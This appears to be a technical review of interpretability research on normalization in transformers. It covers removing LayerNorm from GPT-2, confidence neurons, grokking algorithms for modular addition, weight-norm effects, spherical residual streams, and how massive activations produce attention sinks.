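Removing the norms does not inevitably cause this failure. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, also removed every norm from GPT-2 XL, using a different schedule and auxiliary loss. Their model's loss on The Pile was 2.65, worse than the original's but with no sign of a blow-up.

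### Attribution and the first token

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares several internal measurements across the three versions of each model. A dash means the preprint gives no figure for the control.

| Measurement | Original | Fine-tuned | LayerNorm-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution error, Small | 49% | 58% | 0% |
| Peak length of the first token's vector, Medium | about 3,600 | about 3,600 | 300–500 |
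| Heads with an attention sink, Medium | 55.3% | – | 45.3% |
| Entropy, Medium | 2.86 | – | 2.53 |
| Calibration error, Medium | 0.019 (probably) | – | 0.034 |
| Entropy, XL | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| Calibration error, XL | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

The attribution error is the average gap between a head's direct logit attribution and its true direct effect on the correct token's logit, as a percentage of the average true effect, measured on 1,000 sequences. It had to be zero in the LayerNorm-free model, because the path from the residual stream to the logits is linear, so this result mainly confirms that the code works. The 49% error in the original model means that the frozen-scale estimate, which researchers use routinely, is typically wrong by about half the size of the effect. The increase to 58% after fine-tuning could be chance, since the confidence intervals overlap widely (30 to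 66% and 39 to 75%).

Heimersheim argued that because LayerNorm is easy to remove, freezing it in an analysis is unlikely to hide important behaviour. The 49% figure counts against this, at least for single heads. The argument also conflates two kinds of freezing. An analyst fixes each position's divisor at its own value, which leaves the model's output unchanged. FakeLN gives every position the same divisor, and the model works with this only after retraining. Success with FakeLN is therefore weak evidence about the analyst's approximation.

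In the versions of GPT-2 Medium that keep LayerNorm, the attention block in layer 3 lengthens the first token's vector from about 500 to 3,600, close to ten times the length at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, the first token's vector stays between 300 and 500 throughout the network. The control, which was fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, still has the long vector, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the change.

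The same change occurred without the auxiliary loss, both in some of the team's runs and in Heimersheim's 2024 model, so that loss can't be the whole explanation, even though it directly penalizes unusual lengths. FakeLN's fixed divisor is enough to explain the change. LayerNorm rescales a vector of length 3,600 to an ordinary length before a block reads it, whereas FakeLN leaves it disproportionately long, so shortening it during training can reduce the loss.

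Most attention sinks survived the removal of LayerNorm. The team counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30% of its attention. The share of such heads fell by less than a fifth, while the first token's vector shrank by at least 86%. Most of these sinks therefore don't depend on an extremely long vector, although retraining from scratch is a better test of what produces them. Some of the fall in sinks could come from fine-tuning, since there is no figure for the control.

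### Confidence

Confidence neurons act through the final norm's divisor, so making that divisor constant should disable them. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest confidence neurons to their average activations lowered entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the LayerNorm-free model, neither changed measurably. The effect was also weaker in the fine-tuned control, for unexplained reasons, so fine-tuning may have partly disabled the neurons before the norm was removed.

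The usual weight-based search for confidence neurons still finds the same three neurons in all three versions of the model. This is unsurprising, because their weights have little time to shrink in 500 steps of fine-tuning. Once the final norm is frozen, the prediction loss hardly depends on these weights, and weight decay shrinks them by at most 0.3% at the learning rate and decay setting used. A search based on weights alone can therefore identify confidence neurons in a model where they do nothing. Studies that compare such neurons between models, for instance before and after post-training, also need to intervene on them.

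The confidence neurons of GPT-2 XL are a poor match for those of the smaller models. The online post reports that their effect is about a tenth as strong as in GPT-2 Small and goes the other way, raising the model's confidence. (The preprint's appendix agrees that the effect is reversed but describes the direction inconsistently.)

GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose to 0.034. The preprint gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The estimate lies outside its own interval, so 0.0019 is almost certainly a typo for 0.019. If so, removing LayerNorm nearly doubled the error rather than increasing it eighteenfold.

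The preprint's description of all the LayerNorm-free models as significantly overconfident barely fits GPT-2 XL. Its calibration error rose by only 0.003, and its entropy is higher than that of the control fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, so the control is the more confident model.

Disabled confidence neurons may explain some of the change in the smaller models. Ablating the top three in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small brought its entropy to about 2.785, matching the LayerNorm-free version. Its loss was still about 0.06 lower than that version's. This gap is nearly the whole increase in loss from removing LayerNorm, so something else must account for that increase.

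Kanavalau and colleagues propose another reason why confidence might rise. If the logits $z$ are a linear function of the stream, making the stream slightly longer changes the loss at the rate

$$\sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

where $p_i$ are the predicted probabilities and $y$ is the correct token. This is negative whenever the correct token has the highest logit. With logits of (2, 0) and the first token correct, the loss is 0.127, and doubling the stream's length reduces it to 0.018. Training can thus lower the loss on such tokens just by lengthening the stream. A final norm prevents this because it cancels any change in length.

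Kanavalau's team trained small models without a final norm and found that the logits grew rapidly. An auxiliary loss that pulls the residual stream towards a fixed length largely stopped the growth. They point out that the GPT-2 team's auxiliary loss has a weaker effect because its target is the stream's average length in the current batch, which can rise as the stream grows.

This argument doesn't fully explain overconfidence, though. When a wrong token has the highest logit, a longer stream increases the loss (from 2.13 to 4.02 in the example if the second token is correct), so the pressures to lengthen and shorten the stream should eventually balance on the training data. Baroni and colleagues still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question in 2026.

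### Attribution patching did not improve

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching. A researcher multiplies the gradient of the output by the difference between a component's activations on two prompts, instead of rerunning the model for each component. This assumes that the output responds linearly to the patch, and many researchers blamed LayerNorm for the cases where it doesn't. The gradient through LayerNorm is zero along the residual stream vector itself, so the approximation misses the effect of a large patch in that direction.

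*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests whether removing LayerNorm makes attribution patching more accurate. It uses 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to predict which of two people receives something. It patches the residual stream before each block, where attribution patching is known to perform badly, and compares the estimates with real activation patching. The LayerNorm-free model's error per layer was on average 0.026 higher than the fine-tuned control's, but the standard deviation across layers was 0.082, so there was no clear difference.

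The remaining error must come from other nonlinear steps, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs. The experiment covers only one task and one small model. It also can't show how much of the error LayerNorm causes in the original model, because the rest of the network adapted during fine-tuning and may have become harder to approximate.

### Whether the altered model can stand in for the original

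Heimersheim did not expect GPT-2 and the LayerNorm-free model to share exactly the same mechanisms, and proposed studying the LayerNorm-free model in its own right. It is as good a subject as GPT-2, and easier to analyze, for someone who wants to understand how a capable language model works and doesn't need that model to be GPT-2. Using it to learn about GPT-2 itself requires evidence that removing LayerNorm preserved GPT-2's mechanisms.

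There is some evidence that they did. Fine-tuning used at most about 1% of the original amount of training data, the losses are close, and the patching results on the 480 prompts look very similar in all three versions. Similar losses are weak evidence, because different mechanisms can predict text equally well. The patching results are better evidence, but they cover only one task. They also show only the layers and positions where the information matters, not which heads and neurons process it.

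The fine-tuned control helps separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from that of extra training, but it was trained without the auxiliary loss. Differences between it and the LayerNorm-free model could therefore come from either the missing norms or the auxiliary loss. This is a particular problem for confidence, because the auxiliary loss discourages the variation in length that confidence neurons produce. A second control with both LayerNorm and the auxiliary loss would distinguish these explanations, and fine-tuning GPT-2 Medium takes only a few GPU hours.

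Mechanisms that depend on LayerNorm's divisor must be studied in the original GPT-2. These include confidence neurons, the share of self-repair that passes through the final norm, and probably the long first-token vector. For other mechanisms, a researcher can find a candidate in the LayerNorm-free model and then test it by intervening on the same components in the original.

### RMSNorm and other architectures

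GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while most recent models use RMSNorm. Kanavalau and colleagues tested removal in RMSNorm transformers with 1 to 30 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on simple stories. Their layer, TaperNorm, blends the norm with a fixed rescaling:

$$\text{TaperNorm}(x)=g\,\gamma\odot\frac{x}{\text{rms}(x)}+(1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot x$$

The gate $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm, and falls gradually to 0 in all the chosen layers together. The constant $c$ makes the two terms match as closely as possible when the gate begins to fall, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second learned gain.

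Removing all the norms except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, averaged over six seeds. Removing the final norm too raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%, but training was less reliable, and the average for one model size leaves out a failed run. A LayerNorm version of the method also worked on all four GPT-2 models, and its OpenWebText losses were within 0.03 of the FakeLN models' losses.

These experiments show that small RMSNorm models can learn to work without normalization, but not that the norms could be removed from a finished model such as Llama 3. The gate begins to fall soon after training starts, so the networks do much of their learning while normalization is being phased out. Kanavalau and colleagues also did not test models with the extreme activations common in large language models, where a fixed divisor would probably cause the most trouble.

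For some research, keeping the final norm could work better than removing every norm. The blocks would read the residual stream linearly, while the final norm would still limit the logits and confidence neurons could still act through it. Direct logit attribution would still need a frozen scale for that norm.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the FakeLN method to a model of GPT-2's size whose attention uses sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give tokens exactly zero weight. Removing all 25 norms raised the loss by only 0.0087, but the comparison favors the altered model, which had trained on 1.3 billion more tokens than the model with LayerNorm. After folding the fixed layers into the weights, the researchers first found a large mismatch in the logits, which they traced to low-precision arithmetic. At higher precision, the largest difference was below 0.0001.

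Nobody appears to have tried the method on a model with output norms or QK-norm, where it would have an extra benefit. With a constant divisor, one can fold an output norm's gain into the block's last matrix, and the product of the query and key matrices again determines the attention scores. Baroni's team began work on Pythia but ran out of time, and they also leave open whether removal works in models larger than GPT-2 XL.

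## Small models trained with different normalization and weight norms

Fine-tuning GPT-2 without LayerNorm starts from a network that learned its mechanisms with LayerNorm, so researchers have to train models from scratch under each design to find out whether normalization changes what a network learns. Small transformers that do simple arithmetic take little compute to train, and researchers can work out the algorithms they learn in unusual detail.

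The standard task is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $p$. On a clock face, where $p=12$, 10 plus 3 is 1. There are $p^2$ possible questions, and the network trains on some of them and is tested on the rest. Many networks first memorize the training questions and only much later start answering the others correctly, which researchers call grokking. Most experiments on normalization measure how long this delay lasts, which doesn't reveal the algorithm the network ends up with.

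### Clock and pizza

Networks trained on modular addition often arrange the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=2\pi k/p$$

and a network usually has several circles with different frequencies. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer and concluded that it adds the angles of the two numbers, using identities such as $\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is then

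$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. This algorithm, the clock, has to multiply coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Attention can do this because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the tokens.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, replaced the learned attention weights with constants, so that attention could only add the two embeddings. The network still solved the task for $p=59$, using what they call the pizza algorithm. It starts from the midpoint of the two numbers:

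$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a clock face, the pairs (1, 3), (0, 4) and (6, 10) all add up to 4. Their midpoints lie at 60, 60 and 240 degrees, at distances of 0.87, 0.5 and 0.5 from the centre. The network has to give the same answer at both ends of the line, which requires only absolute values, and ReLU neurons can compute those. Since $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is always within 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, a few absolute values roughly double the midpoint's angle, and the logit becomes

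$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so a single circle can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Circles with other frequencies make up for this. The constant-attention network had 32.8% accuracy when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three. A network with learned attention reached 100% with three.

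Two measurements distinguish the algorithms. Distance irrelevance is close to 0 if the correct answer's logit depends mainly on $a-b$, as in the pizza algorithm, and closer to 1 if it doesn't. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in $E_a$ and in $E_b$. A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings responds identically to both, while multiplication generally makes the responses differ. The pizza formula also explained over 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits after a circle was isolated, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

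To study the transition, Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention $M$ with a constant matrix of ones $J$:

$$M'=\alpha M+(1-\alpha)J$$

As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, networks with circular embeddings switch fairly abruptly from pizza to clock. Wider networks switch at a higher $\alpha$, which Zhong and colleagues attribute to more capable linear layers. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was 6 to 12% with two to four layers. The other networks, a majority at every depth, arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and their algorithms remained unexplained.

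### Whether they are the same algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, among the numbers from 0 to 90, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder alone rules out most of the other numbers.

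A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this. But a neuron with a given frequency is active for a band of neighbouring numbers on its circle, and this band can serve as a remainder. Different frequencies produce different bands, and the correct answer is the number that all of them support. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $p$. For $p=59$, their bound implies that five random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than a tenth of its own value.

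They tested the account on networks with one to four layers and many training settings. First-layer neurons closely matched the form

$$\cos(wa+\phi_a)+\cos(wb+\phi_b)$$

with one frequency per neuron, under both kinds of attention. Replacing the neurons of multilayer perceptrons with fitted curves of this kind usually preserved full accuracy. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed terms in $a+b$.

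In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network also represent the numbers in the same way. They took one clock and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. If attention had already added the angles, the points would have formed a circle with an empty middle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

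Their result is good evidence that attention does not finish adding the angles before the MLP begins, but the other differences that Zhong and colleagues measured remain.

| What is compared | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | correct | correct |
| First-layer neurons | one frequency each | one frequency each |
| Shape formed by their inputs | disc | disc |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
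| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Whether two networks share a mechanism thus depends on how detailed the description is. McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their account is detailed enough to predict how the number of frequencies grows with $p$, but not which questions a damaged network will get wrong. With one circle left, the constant-attention network fails at particular values of $a-b$, while the accuracy of the learned-attention network doesn't depend on $a-b$. Anyone who claims that a mechanism transfers from one architecture to another needs to specify the level of detail at which the two match.

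Normalization can also make measurements misleading. Suppose a network computes midpoints and then rescales them to length 1 before the MLP. The midpoints for (1, 3) and (0, 4), at distances of 0.87 and 0.5, become the same point, and the factor that depends on $a-b$ disappears. The network would still need absolute values to treat both ends of the line alike, but its distance irrelevance would look like a clock's. If one vector contains several circles, a single divisor rescales all of them, so the factor disappears only partly. A higher distance irrelevance after adding a norm is therefore weak evidence of a different algorithm.

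### Weight norm and the length of the delay

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain grokking by comparing how training and test loss depend on it. Above a certain norm, many settings of the weights fit the training data almost perfectly, but only those in a middle range of norms also do well on test data. A network that memorizes at a large norm has almost no training loss left to reduce, so weight decay has to bring the norm down. If it starts at $w_0$ and decays at rate $\gamma$, it reaches the norm $w_c$ at which networks generalize after

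$$t=\frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

so halving the weight decay doubles the delay. Liu and colleagues almost eliminated grokking on an algorithmic task by rescaling the weights to a small fixed norm throughout training. They also produced grokking in image classification, where it doesn't normally occur, by enlarging the initial weights and training on only 1,000 images.

A network can generalize without first reaching a particular norm, as Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They first trained a small multilayer perceptron without fixing its norm, and found that the norm at the moment of generalization varied by only 1 to 2% when they changed the amount of training data. Then, starting shortly after memorization, they rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The table gives the median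 number of steps to generalization, including results for a one-layer attention model without LayerNorm.

| Norm, relative to free training | Multilayer perceptron | Attention model without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks generalized at every norm in the table, but raising the norm by 15 percentage points roughly tripled the time to generalize for the multilayer perceptron and multiplied it by about ten for the attention model. This growth slowed at the highest norms. A norm of 1.30 delayed generalization past 20,000 steps, so someone who stopped training there would have wrongly concluded that it prevents generalization. Rescaling the weights once, without holding the norm fixed afterwards, had little effect because training soon restored the usual norm.

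Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the faster generalization at low norms is indistinguishable from the effect of stronger weight decay. The delayed generalization at high norms is better evidence that the norm itself matters, because stronger weight decay can't produce it. But this evidence depends on the task. On sparse parity, where the network has to tell whether a few relevant bits contain an odd number of ones, they could reach the same slow, high-norm states by weakening the weight decay.

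LayerNorm weakens the connection between weight norm and when a model generalizes. In a one-layer attention model with LayerNorm, the total norm at generalization varied by 15 to 17% with the amount of training data, while the norm of the unembedding varied by only 3 to 5%. Holding any one group of weights at a high norm delayed generalization by at most a factor of two. The final LayerNorm cancels a doubling of everything written to the residual stream, but the unembedding comes after it and still sets the size of the logits. Doubling only one block's output changes the result because that block makes up a larger share of the stream, which may be why holding the earlier weights still had some effect. Matching the total weight norm of a model with LayerNorm and one without therefore doesn't constrain them in the same way.

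These experiments don't show that a different norm leads to a different algorithm. Truong and colleagues saw periodic structure appear in the embeddings while the norm was falling, but they didn't intervene on the circuit, and they describe the link as correlational.

### Where the LayerNorm sits

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, varied where they applied LayerNorm in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo $p=113$. Networks that normalized only the MLP's input generalized fastest, followed by those that normalized the inputs of both blocks. Normalizing only the attention input was slightly faster than using no norm. When they split the attention input, a norm on the values alone sped up generalization considerably. With a norm on the queries and keys alone, the network failed to generalize within 10,000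 epochs, where an epoch is one update on the whole training set.

They suggest that the MLP uses the length of its input as a shortcut for memorizing. To test this, they repeatedly rescaled the MLP's input to length 1 in a network without norms and measured the training loss, without training on the result. The loss rose sharply while the network was memorizing, and less as it began to generalize. A norm before the MLP makes the shortcut unavailable. For queries and keys, they suggest instead that the norm concentrated attention on fewer tokens, while the task requires information from both numbers. RMSNorm and three-layer transformers gave very similar results.

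All four main variants ended up with periodic embeddings. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the solutions resemble those found earlier, but the clock and pizza algorithms both use periodic embeddings, so the placement of normalization could still have changed the algorithm. This is plausible because some placements changed how sharply attention focuses, and Zhong and colleagues found that the role of attention affects which algorithm a network learns. Running Zhong and colleagues' two measurements on Singh's variants would be an easy test, provided the analysis accounts for the rescaling of midpoints.

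A penalty on the length of internal vectors has a similar effect to a norm. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, added the following term to the loss for a vector $h$ with $d$ entries:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\big(\lVert h\rVert-\sqrt d\big)^2$$

In a multilayer perceptron, this reduced the time to generalization from 15,540 epochs under strong weight decay to 2,460. In a transformer with LayerNorm, it reduced the time only from 8,000 epochs to 5,200, perhaps because LayerNorm already limits the use of length.

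Tiwari and colleagues also tracked when periodic structure formed. It passed their threshold at epoch 2,460 with the penalty and at epoch 34,200 in a baseline with weak weight decay. But they report elsewhere that a baseline with the same weight decay never generalized and had a test accuracy of 1.7%. Unless the runs that failed to generalize were shorter, a network can pass their threshold for periodic structure without learning to add.

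### Keeping the residual stream on a sphere

In March 2026, Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, proposed removing length from the residual stream altogether. The network rescales the stream to length 1 before each block and again after adding the block's output:

$$h\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\big(h+F(h)\big),\qquad \Pi(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

A pre-norm transformer normalizes only the input to each block, whereas this projection changes the residual stream and has no learned gain. Yildirim also rescaled each token's unembedding vector to length 1 and multiplied the resulting cosine similarities by 10, so every logit lies between -10 and 10. The table gives the mean number of epochs to generalization among the successful runs from ten seeds.

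| Task | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Sphere, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, learning rate 0.0001 | 54,160 | 51,240 | 2,480 |
| Addition, learning rate 0.0006 | 7,800 | 7,300 | 820 |
| Multiplication | 28,220 | 31,360 | 2,200 |
| Combining permutations | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs) | 38,250 (8 of 10 runs) | no successful runs |

In the last task, the network combines two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, and the order in which they are combined matters. Yildirim argues that the sphere suits addition and multiplication because their solutions lie on circles, but doesn't suit permutations, which need a different structure. The permutation runs used a learning rate of 0.001 and the addition runs did not, so the spherical network may have failed on permutations partly because of the training settings.

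Yildirim examined the learned solution as well as the timing. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the logits kept accuracy above 99%, both with LayerNorm and on the sphere. The functions $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$ explained up to 54% of the variance in MLP activations with LayerNorm and up to 63% on the sphere, but at most 29% on the sphere with weight decay added. Yildirim concludes that the faster networks use the same Fourier-based solution, and expects the sphere to favour the clock algorithm over the pizza algorithm.

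The evidence shows that both designs rely on a few frequencies, but it doesn't show how they combine them. A pizza network would also pass the five-frequency test, because its logits vary with $c$ at one frequency per circle. The variance figures don't rule out a pizza network either, because the clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in a pizza network's logits.

How quickly a network generalizes doesn't show which algorithm it learned either, because two changes that should favour different algorithms both speed up generalization. Yildirim found that a LayerNorm network with uniform attention also generalizes without the long delay, and Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in networks with constant attention.

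### Testing the ingredients separately

The fastest spherical recipe combines the projection, a normalized unembedding, a larger logit scale, embeddings initialized with periodic values and no weight decay. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, November 2026) reports 960 runs that examine these ingredients. The central experiment used one-layer networks without periodic initialization and covered all 16 combinations of the other four ingredients, with ten seeds each. The table gives the mean number of epochs until a run first exceeded 95% test accuracy. All ten runs succeeded unless otherwise noted.

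| Unembedding | Logit scale | Weight decay, no projection | Weight decay and projection | Projection, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10) | 4,500 | none by 50,000 |
| ordinary | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 | none by 50,000 |
| normalized | 1 | 24,680 | 660 | 911 (9 of 10) |
| normalized | 10 | 9,420 | 820 | 1,240 |

With weight decay, the projection made successful runs 8 to 37 times as fast. The ratio of about 10 in the first row probably understates the difference, because it compares ten runs with only two and leaves out the eight failures, which would have taken more than 50,000 epochs.

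Three of the four settings without the projection succeeded in every run when they had weight decay, so the projection is not necessary. All 40 runs with neither the projection nor weight decay failed. The projection is also not sufficient, since all 20 projected runs with neither weight decay nor a normalized unembedding failed. This is probably because a network with a fixed stream length can still increase its logits by enlarging the unembedding, unless weight decay or normalization prevents it.

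The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline, which had no normalization in this experiment. The spherical networks were about ten times as fast as Yildirim's LayerNorm networks, a more usual design, which took 7,800 epochs at the same learning rate.

Hampton and colleagues also replaced the projection with LayerNorm or RMSNorm while keeping the rest of the recipe, and none of those 20 runs generalized. Yildirim's LayerNorm and RMSNorm networks had weight decay, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. The replacement also changes the size of the logits. An RMSNorm with gain 1 scales a 128-entry vector to length 11.3, so if it sits just before the unembedding, the logits can reach 113 instead of 10. In projected networks with weight decay, raising the logit scale from 10 to 100 increased the time to generalization from 820 to 7,422 epochs. Large logits may therefore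 explain some of the failure, but Hampton and colleagues say that their comparison can't separate the effect of logit size from the other effects of the replacement.

The complete recipe was unreliable outside shallow networks. It succeeded in all ten runs with one layer, two of ten with four layers, all ten with six, and none with 10, 11, 12 or 16. The baseline succeeded in at least eight of ten runs at every tested depth above one. In a separate experiment with two layers, both designs generalized in all 25 runs, but only 20 spherical networks were still above 95% at the end of training, compared with 23 baseline networks.

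The recipe worked for multiplication with $p=113$ and addition with $p=97$, but only one of ten runs learned subtraction, and none learned addition with $p=59$. The subtraction failures could fit Yildirim's account, since the order of the numbers matters in subtraction. The failure at $p=59$ is harder to reconcile with that account, because the task has the same circular structure as addition with $p=113$. But it has fewer training questions, about 1,040 instead of 3,830, and Hampton and colleagues initialized the embeddings with the same frequencies for every $p$.

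They state that their experiment doesn't identify the learned circuit, but one of their measurements could easily be mistaken for evidence of a new circuit. After 50,000 epochs, the five strongest frequencies accounted for 49% of the variance in the baseline's embeddings but only 16% in the spherical networks, although every spherical network had solved the task and only two of ten baselines had. The share is probably lower in the spherical networks because, without weight decay, much of the random initial embedding remains even if the network doesn't use it. Ablating the leftover directions would show whether the network uses them.

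### Language models with normalized weights

Loshchilov and colleagues applied a related idea to language in nGPT, a transformer that keeps both its residual stream and its weight vectors at length 1. According to Yildirim, they reported that it trains 4 to 20 times as fast as a standard transformer. Its update is

$$h\;\leftarrow\;\text{Norm}\big(h+\alpha\odot(\text{Norm}(F(h))-h)\big)$$

where $\text{Norm}$ rescales a vector to length 1 and $\alpha$ is a learned step size for each coordinate. Other learned factors rescale the queries, keys, MLP activations and logits. Yildirim suggests that these factors let nGPT get around the constraint where it doesn't suit the data, which would explain why nGPT works on varied text while the strict sphere fails on permutations. Removing the factors from nGPT would test this.

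The design changes how several interpretability tools apply. The size of a weight vector carries no information, because it is always 1. Each update also shrinks what earlier blocks wrote, so the residual stream is no longer a plain sum of block outputs. If $\alpha$ were 0.1 in every coordinate, a contribution would keep 35% of its size after ten further updates, not counting the rescaling. Direct logit attribution can still split the logits exactly if it freezes every divisor and includes all these factors, but multiplying a block's raw output by the unembedding gives a contribution of the wrong size.

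Confidence neurons would have to work slightly differently in nGPT. In GPT-2, they lengthen the residual stream in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero, so the final norm shrinks everything else. In nGPT the stream has a fixed length, but a neuron could still rotate it towards those directions, which would also shrink the logits. nGPT normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, so the neuron's effect would depend on how large its output is relative to the rest of the block's. The architecture therefore allows the same effect on confidence, but only ablations on a trained nGPT can show whether the model uses it.

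## Retraining a large language model with different normalization

Researchers understand massive activations and attention sinks well enough to retrain a large language model with different normalization and test whether the mechanism behind them changes, although they can't yet reverse-engineer a 7-billion-parameter model as completely as a network that adds numbers modulo 59. Massive activations, also called spikes, are extreme values that almost always occur at the first token or at delimiters such as full stops. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. The two tend to occur at the same tokens. Sun and colleagues traced how spikes lead to sinks in Llama and Qwen models, then trained a 7B model with other designs to see which steps are necessary.

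### From spike to sink

The route starts in the MLP of an early layer, which is layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. For tokens that develop a spike, the activation function in this gated MLP changes almost nothing. In a few neurons, the two projections that the MLP multiplies also have nearly the same weights, so these neurons roughly square their input. The amount that the MLP writes into a spike coordinate $k$ is then about

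$$\lambda_k\,(s\cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction of length 1 and $\lambda_k$ is a large constant. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, $\tilde h$ has length 64. A vector in a random direction gives $(s\cdot\tilde h)^2$ of about 1, while one exactly along $s$ gives 4,096. All spike coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions.

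The first token lines up with $s$ whatever word it is. It can attend only to itself, so early attention blocks apply the same linear map to it in every text. In seven models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike in the first position but rarely did so in later positions. Something similar happens to delimiters because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

Later blocks add comparatively little to the spike coordinates, so the spike stays in the residual stream until blocks near the end cancel it by adding an equally large value of the opposite sign. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) supports the idea that the residual stream carries spikes to later layers, because in networks without residual connections, spikes still appeared in early layers but mostly failed to spread further.

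RMSNorm then makes the vectors of different spike tokens nearly identical. For example, the stream vectors (1, -2, 1, 0) and (-2, 1, 2, 0) point in quite different directions. If an MLP adds 300 to the last coordinate of each, RMSNorm with gain 1 returns about (0.01, -0.01, 0.01, 2.00) and (-0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 2.00).

Each attention head computes its keys from these normalized vectors, so a spike token's key is nearly the same in every text. It is in effect a constant key, although the architecture has no parameter for one. Some heads learn queries that match this key better than they match the keys of ordinary tokens, and the spike token becomes an attention sink in those heads.

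An intervention on a trained model confirms that the sink depends at least partly on the spike. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one coordinate of the first token in Llama 3.2 1B just before the MLP that creates the spike. Lowering it from 8.81 to -7.5 or below eliminated the spike, and the first token's average share of attention in the next block fell from 89% to 46%. That is still a large share for one token, so something besides the spike must also contribute to the sink.

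### Training with other norms

The table gives Sun and colleagues' results for four norm designs. The sink ratio is the share of heads in which some position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average.

| Norm design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich norm | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
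| QK-norm variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The QK-norm variant keeps sandwich norm's normalization of block outputs but, on the input side, normalizes only queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces the norm with a function that acts on each coordinate separately:

$$\text{DynamicTanh}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

All three alternatives shrink the spikes at least sevenfold, while sinks remain common and perplexity is no worse. Sun and colleagues conclude that spikes are an unnecessary by-product of pre-norm that the model uses to make sinks. The abstract of the ICML conference version, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks*, also identifies pre-norm as the design choice that makes spikes and sinks occur together.

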